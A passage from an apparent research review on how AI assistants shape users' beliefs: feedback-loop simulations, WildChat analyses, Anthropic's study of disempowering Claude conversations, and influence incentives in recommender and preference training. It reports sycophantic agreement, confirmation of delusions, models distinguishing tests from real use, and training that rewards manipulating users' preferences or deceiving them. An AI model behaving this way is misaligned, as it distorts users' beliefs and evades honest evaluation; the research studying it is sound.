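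Acemoglu and colleagues' result on unequal data is easier to apply. If one group is twice the size of the other and both rely on AI equally, the AI system makes learning worse whenever the larger group, with 67% of the population, supplies more than 80% of the training weight. Giving the smaller group extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separated. Acemoglu and colleagues favour several local systems, each trained on people who know a particular subject. These always improve learning in their model, but this result depends partly on the assumption that each system draws on the right people and that those people rely on it most.

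Personal assistants involve a trade-off, because they could preserve variety across a group while each user stops changing her mind. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 authors who write with AI help. Variety falls faster, and ends lower, when the shared model keeps learning from their text. When the updates draw only on each author's own writing, final variety is about three times as high as when they draw only on the group's (0.171 against 0.057). But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which a personal assistant matches its user's preferences closely, so she trusts it and uses it more, and its growing influence can keep her attached to the preferences it learned earlier.

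### One hundred simulated townspeople

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with views on a question from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. One question was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as a failure to her own ideals for not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. Another copy of the model played an authority that read all 100 views and broadcast a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. A different model scored each view from 0 to 1.

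On all four questions, the views converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, the group began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9.

The feedback loop should make views converge, but it doesn't explain the drift to 0.9, because pooling the views of two balanced camps should produce a consensus near the middle. Something else pushed the group, perhaps GPT-4.1 Nano's own leaning on the question or a tendency to favour whichever view was slightly more popular. The scale may also exaggerate the drift. For example, when asked whether public discourse had become stupider, some simulated people moved to the fairly moderate view that it had worsened mainly for social, political and media reasons.

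Researchers can test whether a model has a built-in leaning. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* paired simulated people who already agreed and had one try to persuade the other. If opinions shift consistently in one direction across many such pairs, the model's own bias is a likely cause. Instructions can also affect the results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran a simulated game of telephone without the instructions about accuracy, to see how the model passed on messages by default. The most direct check on the lock-in simulation would be to rerun it with an authority that can't see the group's views. If the views still ended at 0.9, the feedback loop would not be needed to explain that result.

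### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, since most of these came from automated use of the site. They then tested whether the ideas in users' messages became less varied, and whether the trend in variety turned downwards when a new version of a model arrived.

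They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the chats and arranged them in a tree, with narrow concepts such as "prenatal checkup" at the tips and broader groups nearer the trunk. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. To measure variety, they repeatedly pick two concepts, u and v, and find the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and Tᵤᵥ the number in that branch,

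D = 1 − log(average of T/Tᵤᵥ) / log T

Suppose every pair of concepts in a tree of a million shares a branch of 1,000. The ratio is 1,000, so D is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. D is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Unlike the effective number used for the Copenhagen study, D takes account of how closely ideas are related. But it is very sensitive to repetition, so a few popular prompts could lower it a great deal. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, the average ratio is about 10,000 and D falls to 0.33. D can also miss disagreement because it measures what people write about, and a supporter and an opponent of the parking charge may mention exactly the same concepts.

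Over the year, the overall variety of value-related concepts fell for GPT-4 users and rose for GPT-3.5 users. Both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but they don't think this fully explains the difference.

The results at version changes are more consistent. Data were available for three changes, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues looked for a kink, meaning a sudden change in the slope of the trend, on the day the site switched versions. They argue that most other influences change gradually and so shouldn't produce one. On their main measure, all three kinks pointed downwards and were significant. The result for the last GPT-3.5 change is doubtful, because only two of the six measures of variety showed a significant fall, and one pointed upwards.

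A kink in the trend for the whole population could also come from new users joining, so they followed individuals among the most active 1% of users. After each version change, these users' variety tended to fall on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, the p-value was 0.07, meaning that an effect at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if version changes made no difference.

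This is reasonable evidence that people used the new versions somewhat differently, but weak evidence for a loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways at once. If the new version refuses more political questions, users will raise a narrower range of them without changing any belief. If it is better at one popular task, people will use it for that task more often. A loop also requires the new version to have learned from people whom the old one influenced, and the chats can't show that. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occur.

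The users may also be unusual. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), the chats come from people who agreed to share them on Hugging Face, a platform popular with AI developers, although Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat's users with those of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found enough differences to warn that results from WildChat may not apply to the average user.

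### One lap in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, comes closer to showing cause and effect. The study began with 50 people judging sets of 12 faces. Half the sets were sadder and half were happier, but participants called 53% of them "more sad". This bias was strongest at first and shrank as they went on, although nobody corrected them.

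Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on those 5,000 judgments. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". The same program was 96% accurate after training on correct answers, so the extra bias came from learning to imitate people. When the researchers instead trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad". Nothing in the faces could predict a random answer, so the best strategy was always to give the more common one. In the same way, a small bias in noisy human judgments can become a large bias in a model trained to predict them.

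The biased AI system in the face experiment described earlier was trained on people's judgments. Before working with it, the 50 participants called 49.9% of the sets of faces "more sad". That rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the system and 61.4% in the last. Participants gave these answers before seeing the system's answer for each set, so they had learned the bias rather than copying it.

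When people replaced the program in the chain, the bias didn't grow. Part of the difference came from whose judgments participants thought they were seeing. Those who saw another person's judgments changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 32% when the researchers presented human judgments as an AI system's. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, the label "AI" can raise λ₂ even if the advice is no better.

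The effect also occurs with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* finds that GPT-4o and other language models judged competence from faces with a larger bias than people did, so image-recognition programs are not the only models that exaggerate human biases.

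People can become more accurate in the same way. In another task, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. With an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their average bias rose only from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, though participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

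These experiments show each link of a feedback loop, but they go around it only once. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second program on answers from the people whom the first had biased, so we don't know whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. Their program exaggerated a bias because the human answers were noisy, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' theorem beliefs go wrong because people and the model repeatedly count the same evidence.

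### When people stop gathering evidence

A loop can also do damage without bias or double counting if people stop producing the evidence that everyone else relies on. The term "knowledge collapse" covers both this possibility and the narrowing of available ideas. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) is about the narrowing.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of one's own situation. A good decision needs both, and people often acquire them together. Suppose a nurse reads the timetable to plan her journey to work, notices that no train runs at five in the morning, and mentions it on the town's forum. If an AI agent plans her journey instead, she gets to work just as well or better, but she doesn't read the timetable, so she doesn't notice the gap or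 post about it.

In their model, accurate personal advice helps every user at the time but reduces the effort people put into learning. If effort falls steeply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Society can therefore be better off with advice that is less accurate than it could be, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making it less precise. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. If AI systems can generate some knowledge themselves, the same forces operate, but general knowledge doesn't fall to zero.

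The sign to look for in this case is a fall in what people contribute, because checking every answer for slant would reveal nothing wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there. The decline fits the model, but it need not mean that programmers know less, since AI may have mainly replaced questions that others had already answered.

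Critics dispute how far the result applies to real societies. Kallel argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed and that the remedy is better pooling of validated human knowledge, which is consistent with the model itself. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes generations don't overlap and everyone in a cohort makes the same effort. In a real town, older residents pass on what they know, and some people read timetables because they enjoy it. Robbins argues that including these features would change the model's main results about stability. The objection matters most for the prediction of total collapse. The more modest prediction, that people learn less about a subject when an AI system handles it for them, doesn't depend on the assumptions Robbins criticizes.

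### A trial that opens and closes the loop

Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials. They suggest that AI companies could run them on their own users, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A trial that tests for a loop must vary whether the model learns from people it has influenced. Giving some users a new version and others an old one would repeat the problem with WildChat.

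An inexpensive first step would be to extend Glickman and Sharot's experiment to more rounds and run it as two separate chains. In the first chain, each new program would learn from the people who had just worked with the previous program. In the second, each would learn from people who had never seen one. If the bias grew from round to round only in the first chain, the feedback loop would be the cause. Researchers already run similar chains. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, for example, a story passes through several stages, and the experimenters vary whether people or AI handle each stage.

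Testing beliefs that people care about would take a larger trial. Researchers could recruit 75 communities, such as residents' associations, with 80 members each. In every community, 40 members would use an assistant for a year and the other 40 would only write about the same subjects each month. The researchers would randomly assign 25 communities to each of three arrangements:

- Closed loop: every month the researchers retrain the assistant on what its users have written.
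- Open loop: every month they retrain it on the same amount of text from the members who don't use it.
- No updates: the assistant stays as it was at the start.

Every update would begin from the same base model, so only the training text would differ. Comparing the closed and open loops would measure the effect of learning from people the assistant had influenced, and comparing the open loop with no updates would measure the effect of new versions in general. Because the trial tests the loop through one particular assistant, it wouldn't need people AI has never influenced, who may no longer exist. If users talked with the other members, the trial could underestimate the effect.

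The community has to be the unit of analysis, because its members influence one another through the assistant. By the earlier rule of thumb (16/d²), 25 communities in each arrangement would be enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between communities, but not a much smaller one.

The researchers should know the answers to some questions that the participants can't already answer, such as how much a charge reduced traffic in a distant town. Each month, every participant would receive a little real evidence. In the first two months, all of it would come from unusual weeks that make the charge look more effective than it was, which the researchers would disclose at the end of the study. From the third month, the evidence would be representative. If Qiu and colleagues are right and trust is high enough, the closed-loop communities should stay closer to the early error and become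 more certain of it, while the open-loop communities recover. If both recover equally well, double counting through the assistant has little effect at the levels of trust people actually have.

Participants would answer without the assistant, and again a month after losing access to it. On questions of value, the researchers would compare the effective number of reasons people give. They would also record how often participants opened the monthly evidence themselves. If the assistant's users stopped reading it even in the communities without updates, that would support Acemoglu and colleagues' account, and keeping influenced text out of the training data would not solve the problem.

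## Monitoring assistants in everyday use

A company that runs an AI assistant can look for effects on users' judgement in their existing conversations, without recruiting volunteers or setting them tasks. Real use also reveals things that tests may miss. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to tell tests from real use, although this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly.

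A transcript contains only what was typed, so it doesn't show what the user believed beforehand, what they did afterwards, or what would have happened without the assistant.

### One week of Claude conversations

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto carried out the first large study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* They analysed 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

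- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- the person's value judgments don't reflect their own values;
- the person's actions don't fit their values.

Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give her a wrong idea of which other jobs would suit her. She might start to value titles and pay over the creative work she cares about. Or she might send a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out her real motives.

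This definition combines the accuracy standard with fidelity to a person's own values, but mostly leaves out the capacity to change course later. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who values lasting friendships but lives where they are hard to keep is not disempowered in their sense. So Ruth's lapsed friendships alone would not count as harm under this definition.

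Since transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of the three outcomes. They compare this with seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This control creates the potential for disempowerment, even though a good doctor doesn't disempower the patient.

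A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of potential. A conversation might be rated severe if the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if a user said they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases, so no researcher had to read a user's conversation.

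| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column counts conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back and said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower limit, because people who regret something may never tell the assistant. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the rating against, so errors could also have inflated the figures.

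In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, the assistant agreed too readily with the user's suspicions more often than it invented facts, which was rare. Those suspicions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. The user then built on the assistant's agreement, and in most cases the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

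Personal topics had the highest rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. Software development came up in about 40% of all conversations, but its rate was below 1%. A company's overall rate could therefore fall just because more programmers signed up, so the rates for each topic are more informative.

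The scale also doesn't measure improvement. A conversation in which an assistant corrects a user's mistake is rated "none", so Martin's three evenings on the moon landings would get the same rating as a request for a recipe. To find out whether an assistant does more good than harm, a company would have to count corrected beliefs as well.

### How false alarms change the count

At a rate of 1 in 1,300, ten million conversations would include about 7,700 with severe potential for distorting beliefs. This number is very sensitive to false positives, which are conversations the rating model flags by mistake. The table shows the breakdown of ten million conversations if the model caught every real case but also flagged some of the others.

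| Share of other conversations flagged by mistake | Flagged | False positives | Real cases | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,700 | 0 | 7,700 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,700 | 1,000 | 6,700 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 7,700 | 5,000 | 2,700 | 1 in 3,700 |

If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

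False positives also make changes in the number of real cases harder to see. If the real cases in the bottom row doubled to 5,400, the number of flags would rise by only 35%, from 7,700 to 10,400.

Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations with a person's. The ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. This is a useful check, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure an error rate of 1 in 2,000. An assessor would need about 6,000 harmless conversations without a single false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that.

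Many of the false positives are probably still troubling conversations, but with moderate rather than severe potential for distorting beliefs. Moderate potential was about five times as common as severe potential. If the model rated one in eight of the moderate cases as severe, that alone would produce false positives in about 1 in 2,000 of all conversations. The first filter also missed real cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

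The simplest remedy is for people to read a random sample of flagged conversations that users have agreed to share. If they judge 70 out of 200 to be severe, the company can multiply its count of flagged conversations by 0.35. But the readers won't always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

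A count of conversations also doesn't show how many people had them. The 7,700 conversations could come from 7,700 users or from 77 users with a hundred each. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million people. The share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users show these signs every week, to 7.8%, if they are different users each week.

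### Why the rate rose, and why users approved

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

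New models are one possible cause, because the rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually for several months, and a new model alone should produce a sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude or ask its advice. GeekWire describes a Microsoft study that found a similar rise in advice-seeking on its assistant Copilot, so the change in use was probably not limited to Claude.

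The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose 3 out of 100 rated conversations have moderate or severe potential and 40 are complaints about broken code. If better models reduce the complaints to 10, the same 3 conversations are now out of 70, so the rate rises from 3% to 4.3% even though users' judgement hasn't changed. A company could separate the effect of the models from these other causes by giving old and new models the same user messages and rating the answers.

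Users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to others, for all three kinds of potential. A developer that trains its models on such ratings may therefore reward the behaviour it is trying to detect. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A company that relied on complaints would hear from some users who regretted a message, but from few who had come to believe something false.

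### What one conversation can establish

Suppose Daniel tells an assistant that his brother missed their father's seventieth birthday and sent only a short text. He asks for help with a reply. The assistant drafts one and adds that Daniel's brother seems to take the family for granted. Daniel answers that he had never seen it that way but it explains a lot, and that he will send the draft unchanged.

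Guingrich and colleagues divide belief offloading into three conditions: uptake (the belief depends on what the system produced), formation (the person reasons from the belief or acts on it) and integration (the belief lasts and guides the person in other situations).

| Condition | What Daniel's transcript shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | He says he had never seen it that way | Whether he would have reached the same view after talking to his sister |
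| Formation | He uses the belief to explain his brother's behaviour and plans to send the message | Whether he sent it |
| Integration | Nothing | Whether he still believes it at Christmas and treats his brother differently |

Whether Daniel's case counts depends on which part of the paper one follows. The formal definition requires all three conditions, but according to the discussion, the first two may be enough, and the third marks the point at which the belief becomes stable. A company could check the first two from a single conversation, but to check the third it would have to find out what Daniel believed later. Reporting separate counts for the two standards would avoid the ambiguity.

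Belief offloading also differs from disempowerment. If Daniel's brother does take the family for granted, Daniel may have offloaded a belief, but the belief is accurate. There is no way to check this from the transcript, because the assistant and the rating model both have only Daniel's side of the story.

Daniel asked for wording and also received a judgment, an example of what Guingrich and colleagues call unintentional offloading. A search for users who ask an assistant what to think would miss cases like his. Missing them affects one of Anthropic's main conclusions, that users mostly give up their judgment voluntarily by asking questions such as "am I wrong?" Sharma and colleagues define two of their three kinds of potential by what users delegate, so their method is bound to find many users who asked.

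Rating conversations one at a time also misses a slant that is noticeable only across many of them. The answer Joan received about parking charges would probably pass, because it was accurate and she kept control of her decision. To find what it left out, a company would have to group thousands of answers about parking charges and count how often each consideration appears, much as Wright and colleagues did with their 155 topics.

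### What other studies add

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) looks more closely at conversations in which people ask what to do in their own lives. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from unique users, and found about 38,000 of this kind. A model rated Claude as sycophantic in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer (18% versus 9%).

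About 22% of the people asking for guidance mentioned that they had also consulted friends, family, professionals or other sources. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked, and it proposes follow-up interviews.

Other companies published large analyses of real use in 2026, mainly describing what people ask about. Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* sorts more than 500,000 health conversations by topic and intent, and finds that nearly one in five concerned the symptoms or condition of the user or someone else. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) regularly reports whether people use ChatGPT to ask for information, get something done or express themselves. Such data show where effects on judgement are likely to matter most, but don't measure them.

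Claude's rates can't substitute for the missing ones, because assistants behave differently. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures behaviours linked to users' delusions. The rate of one such behaviour, labelled "grand significance", was 6.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies now have newer models. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions so other companies can apply them to their own assistants.

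Outsiders can monitor some changes in assistants without access to users' conversations. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a test in which five chatbot configurations judged 40 presidential actions and 15 proposed reforms twice a day for 30 days. The judgments were fairly stable, but the paper identifies three changes to the services that shifted them for days or permanently, with little or no sign in the interface. An auditor who runs such a check can tell when an assistant's advice has changed and then look for a change in its users.

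### Following people over time

Ruth drifted away from her friends over the year, but her conversations might not look alarming when read one at a time. For this reason, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) argues that researchers should look for patterns across conversations. It treats reliance on an AI, including for comfort, as a problem only when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces a person's autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that research on AI's psychological effects still lacks long-term studies and often uses small samples.

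Repeated surveys would fill part of this gap. A company could invite a random sample of users to join a panel, and ask their permission to link their survey answers to ratings of their conversations. It would ask them at the start, after a month and after a year what they think about particular issues, whom they turn to for advice and how often they see friends. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of data, using automated analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. Linking someone's conversations over a year creates a very intimate record, so panel members should be able to leave and have their data deleted.

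To find out whether the assistant caused a change, the company needs a comparison group as well as surveys. It could create one by giving a feature such as memory to a random half of the panel first. The MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial alongside Phang and colleagues' study, but everyone in it used ChatGPT. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out that the trial therefore couldn't separate the effects of AI from other influences, such as seasonal changes in mood.

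Rare outcomes also require large groups. Suppose a company hopes that a new version will halve severe cases, from 1 in 1,300 conversations to 1 in 2,600. It would need about 61,000 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every conversation came from a different person. If the rating model also flags 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, the number rises to about 600,000, because most of the flags would appear in both groups. A large provider could collect that many quickly, but an outside team with a few hundred volunteers could not, and would do better to study common outcomes such as whom people ask for advice.

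Regret may come months after a conversation. Daniel might be pleased with his message in June but regret it in December, when his brother skips Christmas dinner. The company should therefore ask about particular decisions, such as whether Daniel would send the same message again, and should include people who have stopped using the assistant. It should also check facts where it can, since people who hold a false belief have no reason to regret it.

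Outside researchers need access because a company has an interest in the result, and because its rating model may share blind spots with the assistant it rates. Anthropic has begun a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the outside researchers choose the questions, Anthropic's system analyses about 250,000 conversations for each group, and only aggregate findings leave the company. This protects users, but the researchers can't read the conversations behind a surprising figure.

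Such arrangements are still uncommon. The Center for Humane Technology says that almost every researcher it has asked about AI's psychological and social effects has had trouble getting data. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that average effects can hide serious harm to a few people, and that only the companies hold the long-term individual data that would reveal it. It recommends that governments mandate access for independent researchers. In testimony to the US Congress, King (2025) asked for developers to track and report measures of harm as well.

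Researchers can also ask users to donate their chat histories, an approach the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics has explored. Research on donated histories doesn't depend on a company's choice of questions or rating model, and researchers can interview the donors and survey them again later. But donors are volunteers, and they may leave out the conversations they most regret.

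## Finding out whether training rewards changing the user, and removing that reward

Monitoring can show that an assistant's users are changing. To prevent unwanted change, a developer also needs to know whether training rewards it. Suppose a music app scores a point whenever Helen, who likes jazz, plays a recommended song to the end. The app can score more by finding better jazz, or by getting her used to a kind of pop that it has plenty of and that listeners rarely switch off. Training tries many small variations in what the app recommends and keeps those that score well. If the app scores higher once Helen's taste has changed, training will tend to keep the recommendations that changed it, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Researchers call this reward for changing the user an influence incentive.

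### Better predictions or more predictable people

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term in its title for changes that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender that predicts clicks can improve its predictions by learning more about its users. It can also improve them by causing such a shift, either by changing users' interests or by driving away people whose interests are hard to predict. An assessor who compares this year's users with last year's might confuse these two kinds of shift, and should follow the same people over time to tell them apart.

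The idea that a prediction can change what it predicts is older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. A recommender's predictions can instead make themselves come true. If the app predicts that Helen will play pop and shows her little else, she will play pop. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, however much the predictions affect the events, but often undesirable. A recommender's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it has left its users' tastes unchanged. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that a firm whose predictions have enough influence can steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for it.

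An influence incentive can also exist without having any effect. If an app learns only from Helen's next click, its training doesn't reinforce making her easier to please next month. Krueger and colleagues showed that a new training method can make a system act on such a hidden incentive even though the reward stays the same. In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its past self, and cooperating lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should never cooperate, and with simple training it didn't. They then trained several copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so the replacement step favoured them. In a simulated news recommender, this method made users' interests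 drift earlier, faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that it never benefited from changing one. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender. A developer who relies on a system ignoring the future should therefore repeat such tests whenever the training method changes.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted almost all of them toward similar tastes that made their choices easiest to predict. A recommender trained only on the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement. The result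 therefore shows that training can find this strategy where it works, but not how often it would work in real products.

### Preferences as part of what the system changes

Most methods of training AI on human preferences assume that the preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In the standard model, a system takes an action a in a state of the world s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed rule gives the result a score. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action now changes both the world and the person:

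(s, θ) and action a lead to (s′, θ′), with score R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same event can get a high score under one θ and a low score under another, so someone has to decide which θ's scores count.

Helen's case shows how much depends on that decision. Serving her jazz earns 5 points a month for ten months, or 50 in total. If the app pushes pop, she gives it 2 points a month for the first two months, while she still prefers jazz, and 8 a month for the other eight, or 68 in total. Judged by her original taste, the pop path would score only 12, with 2 points a month for the first two months and 1 a month after that. Judged by her later taste, the pop path would score 80 and the jazz path 20. Making no recommendations would score 15 by either taste.

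| Path | Engagement as it happens | By her original taste | By her later taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve jazz | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Push pop | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| No recommendations | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Pushing pop lowers the score by 3 points a month for two months and raises it by 3 a month afterwards, so the total is higher from the fifth month on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the change permanently raises the average score, a system that adds up scores as they happen will cause the change, provided it counts scores far enough into the future.

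They compare eight goals a developer might give a system. The table applies them to Helen, assuming she would have kept liking jazz without the app.

| What the system maximises | Path for Helen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each month's score by her taste that month | Pop | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The whole path by her final taste | Pop | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| The whole path by her first taste | Jazz | Can hold her to a taste she would have outgrown |
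| The path by the tastes she would have had without the app | Jazz | Gives no credit for improving on those tastes |
| Each month's score, using only paths that leave her tastes to develop as they would have | Jazz | Often allows only inaction |
| The next score only | Jazz | Can favour clickbait |
| The path by one taste that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
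| A path no worse than inaction by every taste | Jazz | Often allows only inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained for long-term engagement come closest to the first goal. Preference training of language models resembles the second, because people rate an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered them or hidden something from them. Even the third goal can change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

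### No worse than doing nothing

The last goal in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A path passes their test if it scores at least as high as inaction under every preference the person could come to have. Serving jazz passes because it scores 50 and 20, both above inaction's 15. Pushing pop, the path with the most engagement, fails because it scores only 12 under Helen's original taste. The system must then choose a passing path that no other passing path beats under one preference without scoring lower under another. In Helen's case, that path is serving jazz.

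This test compares a path's score under each taste only with inaction's score under the same taste, so unlike Pettigrew's averaging, it doesn't require a point to mean the same thing for different selves.

The test favours doing nothing because inaction always passes, while any other path has to satisfy every taste the system could produce. Each additional taste gives those paths another way to fail. Suppose Helen's later taste gave the jazz path 14 points instead of 20. Jazz would then fail too, and the app would have to stop recommending music, even though she would never acquire that later taste if the app kept recommending jazz.

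In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories that he doesn't want to see. If he came to believe them, he would always want to see them. Each version of Bob rejects what the other wants, so only inaction passes. The researchers also point out that the same numbers can fit a change that most people would welcome. They could fit Martin giving up his moon-landing theory, for example, if an assistant's evidence annoyed him at first but he was later glad of it. The two cases are identical in the mathematical model, so a developer also needs one of the standards for judging a change.

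### When users' ratings supply the reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when users' approval is the reward. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained Meta model, and repeatedly updated it to earn more thumbs up from users simulated by language models.

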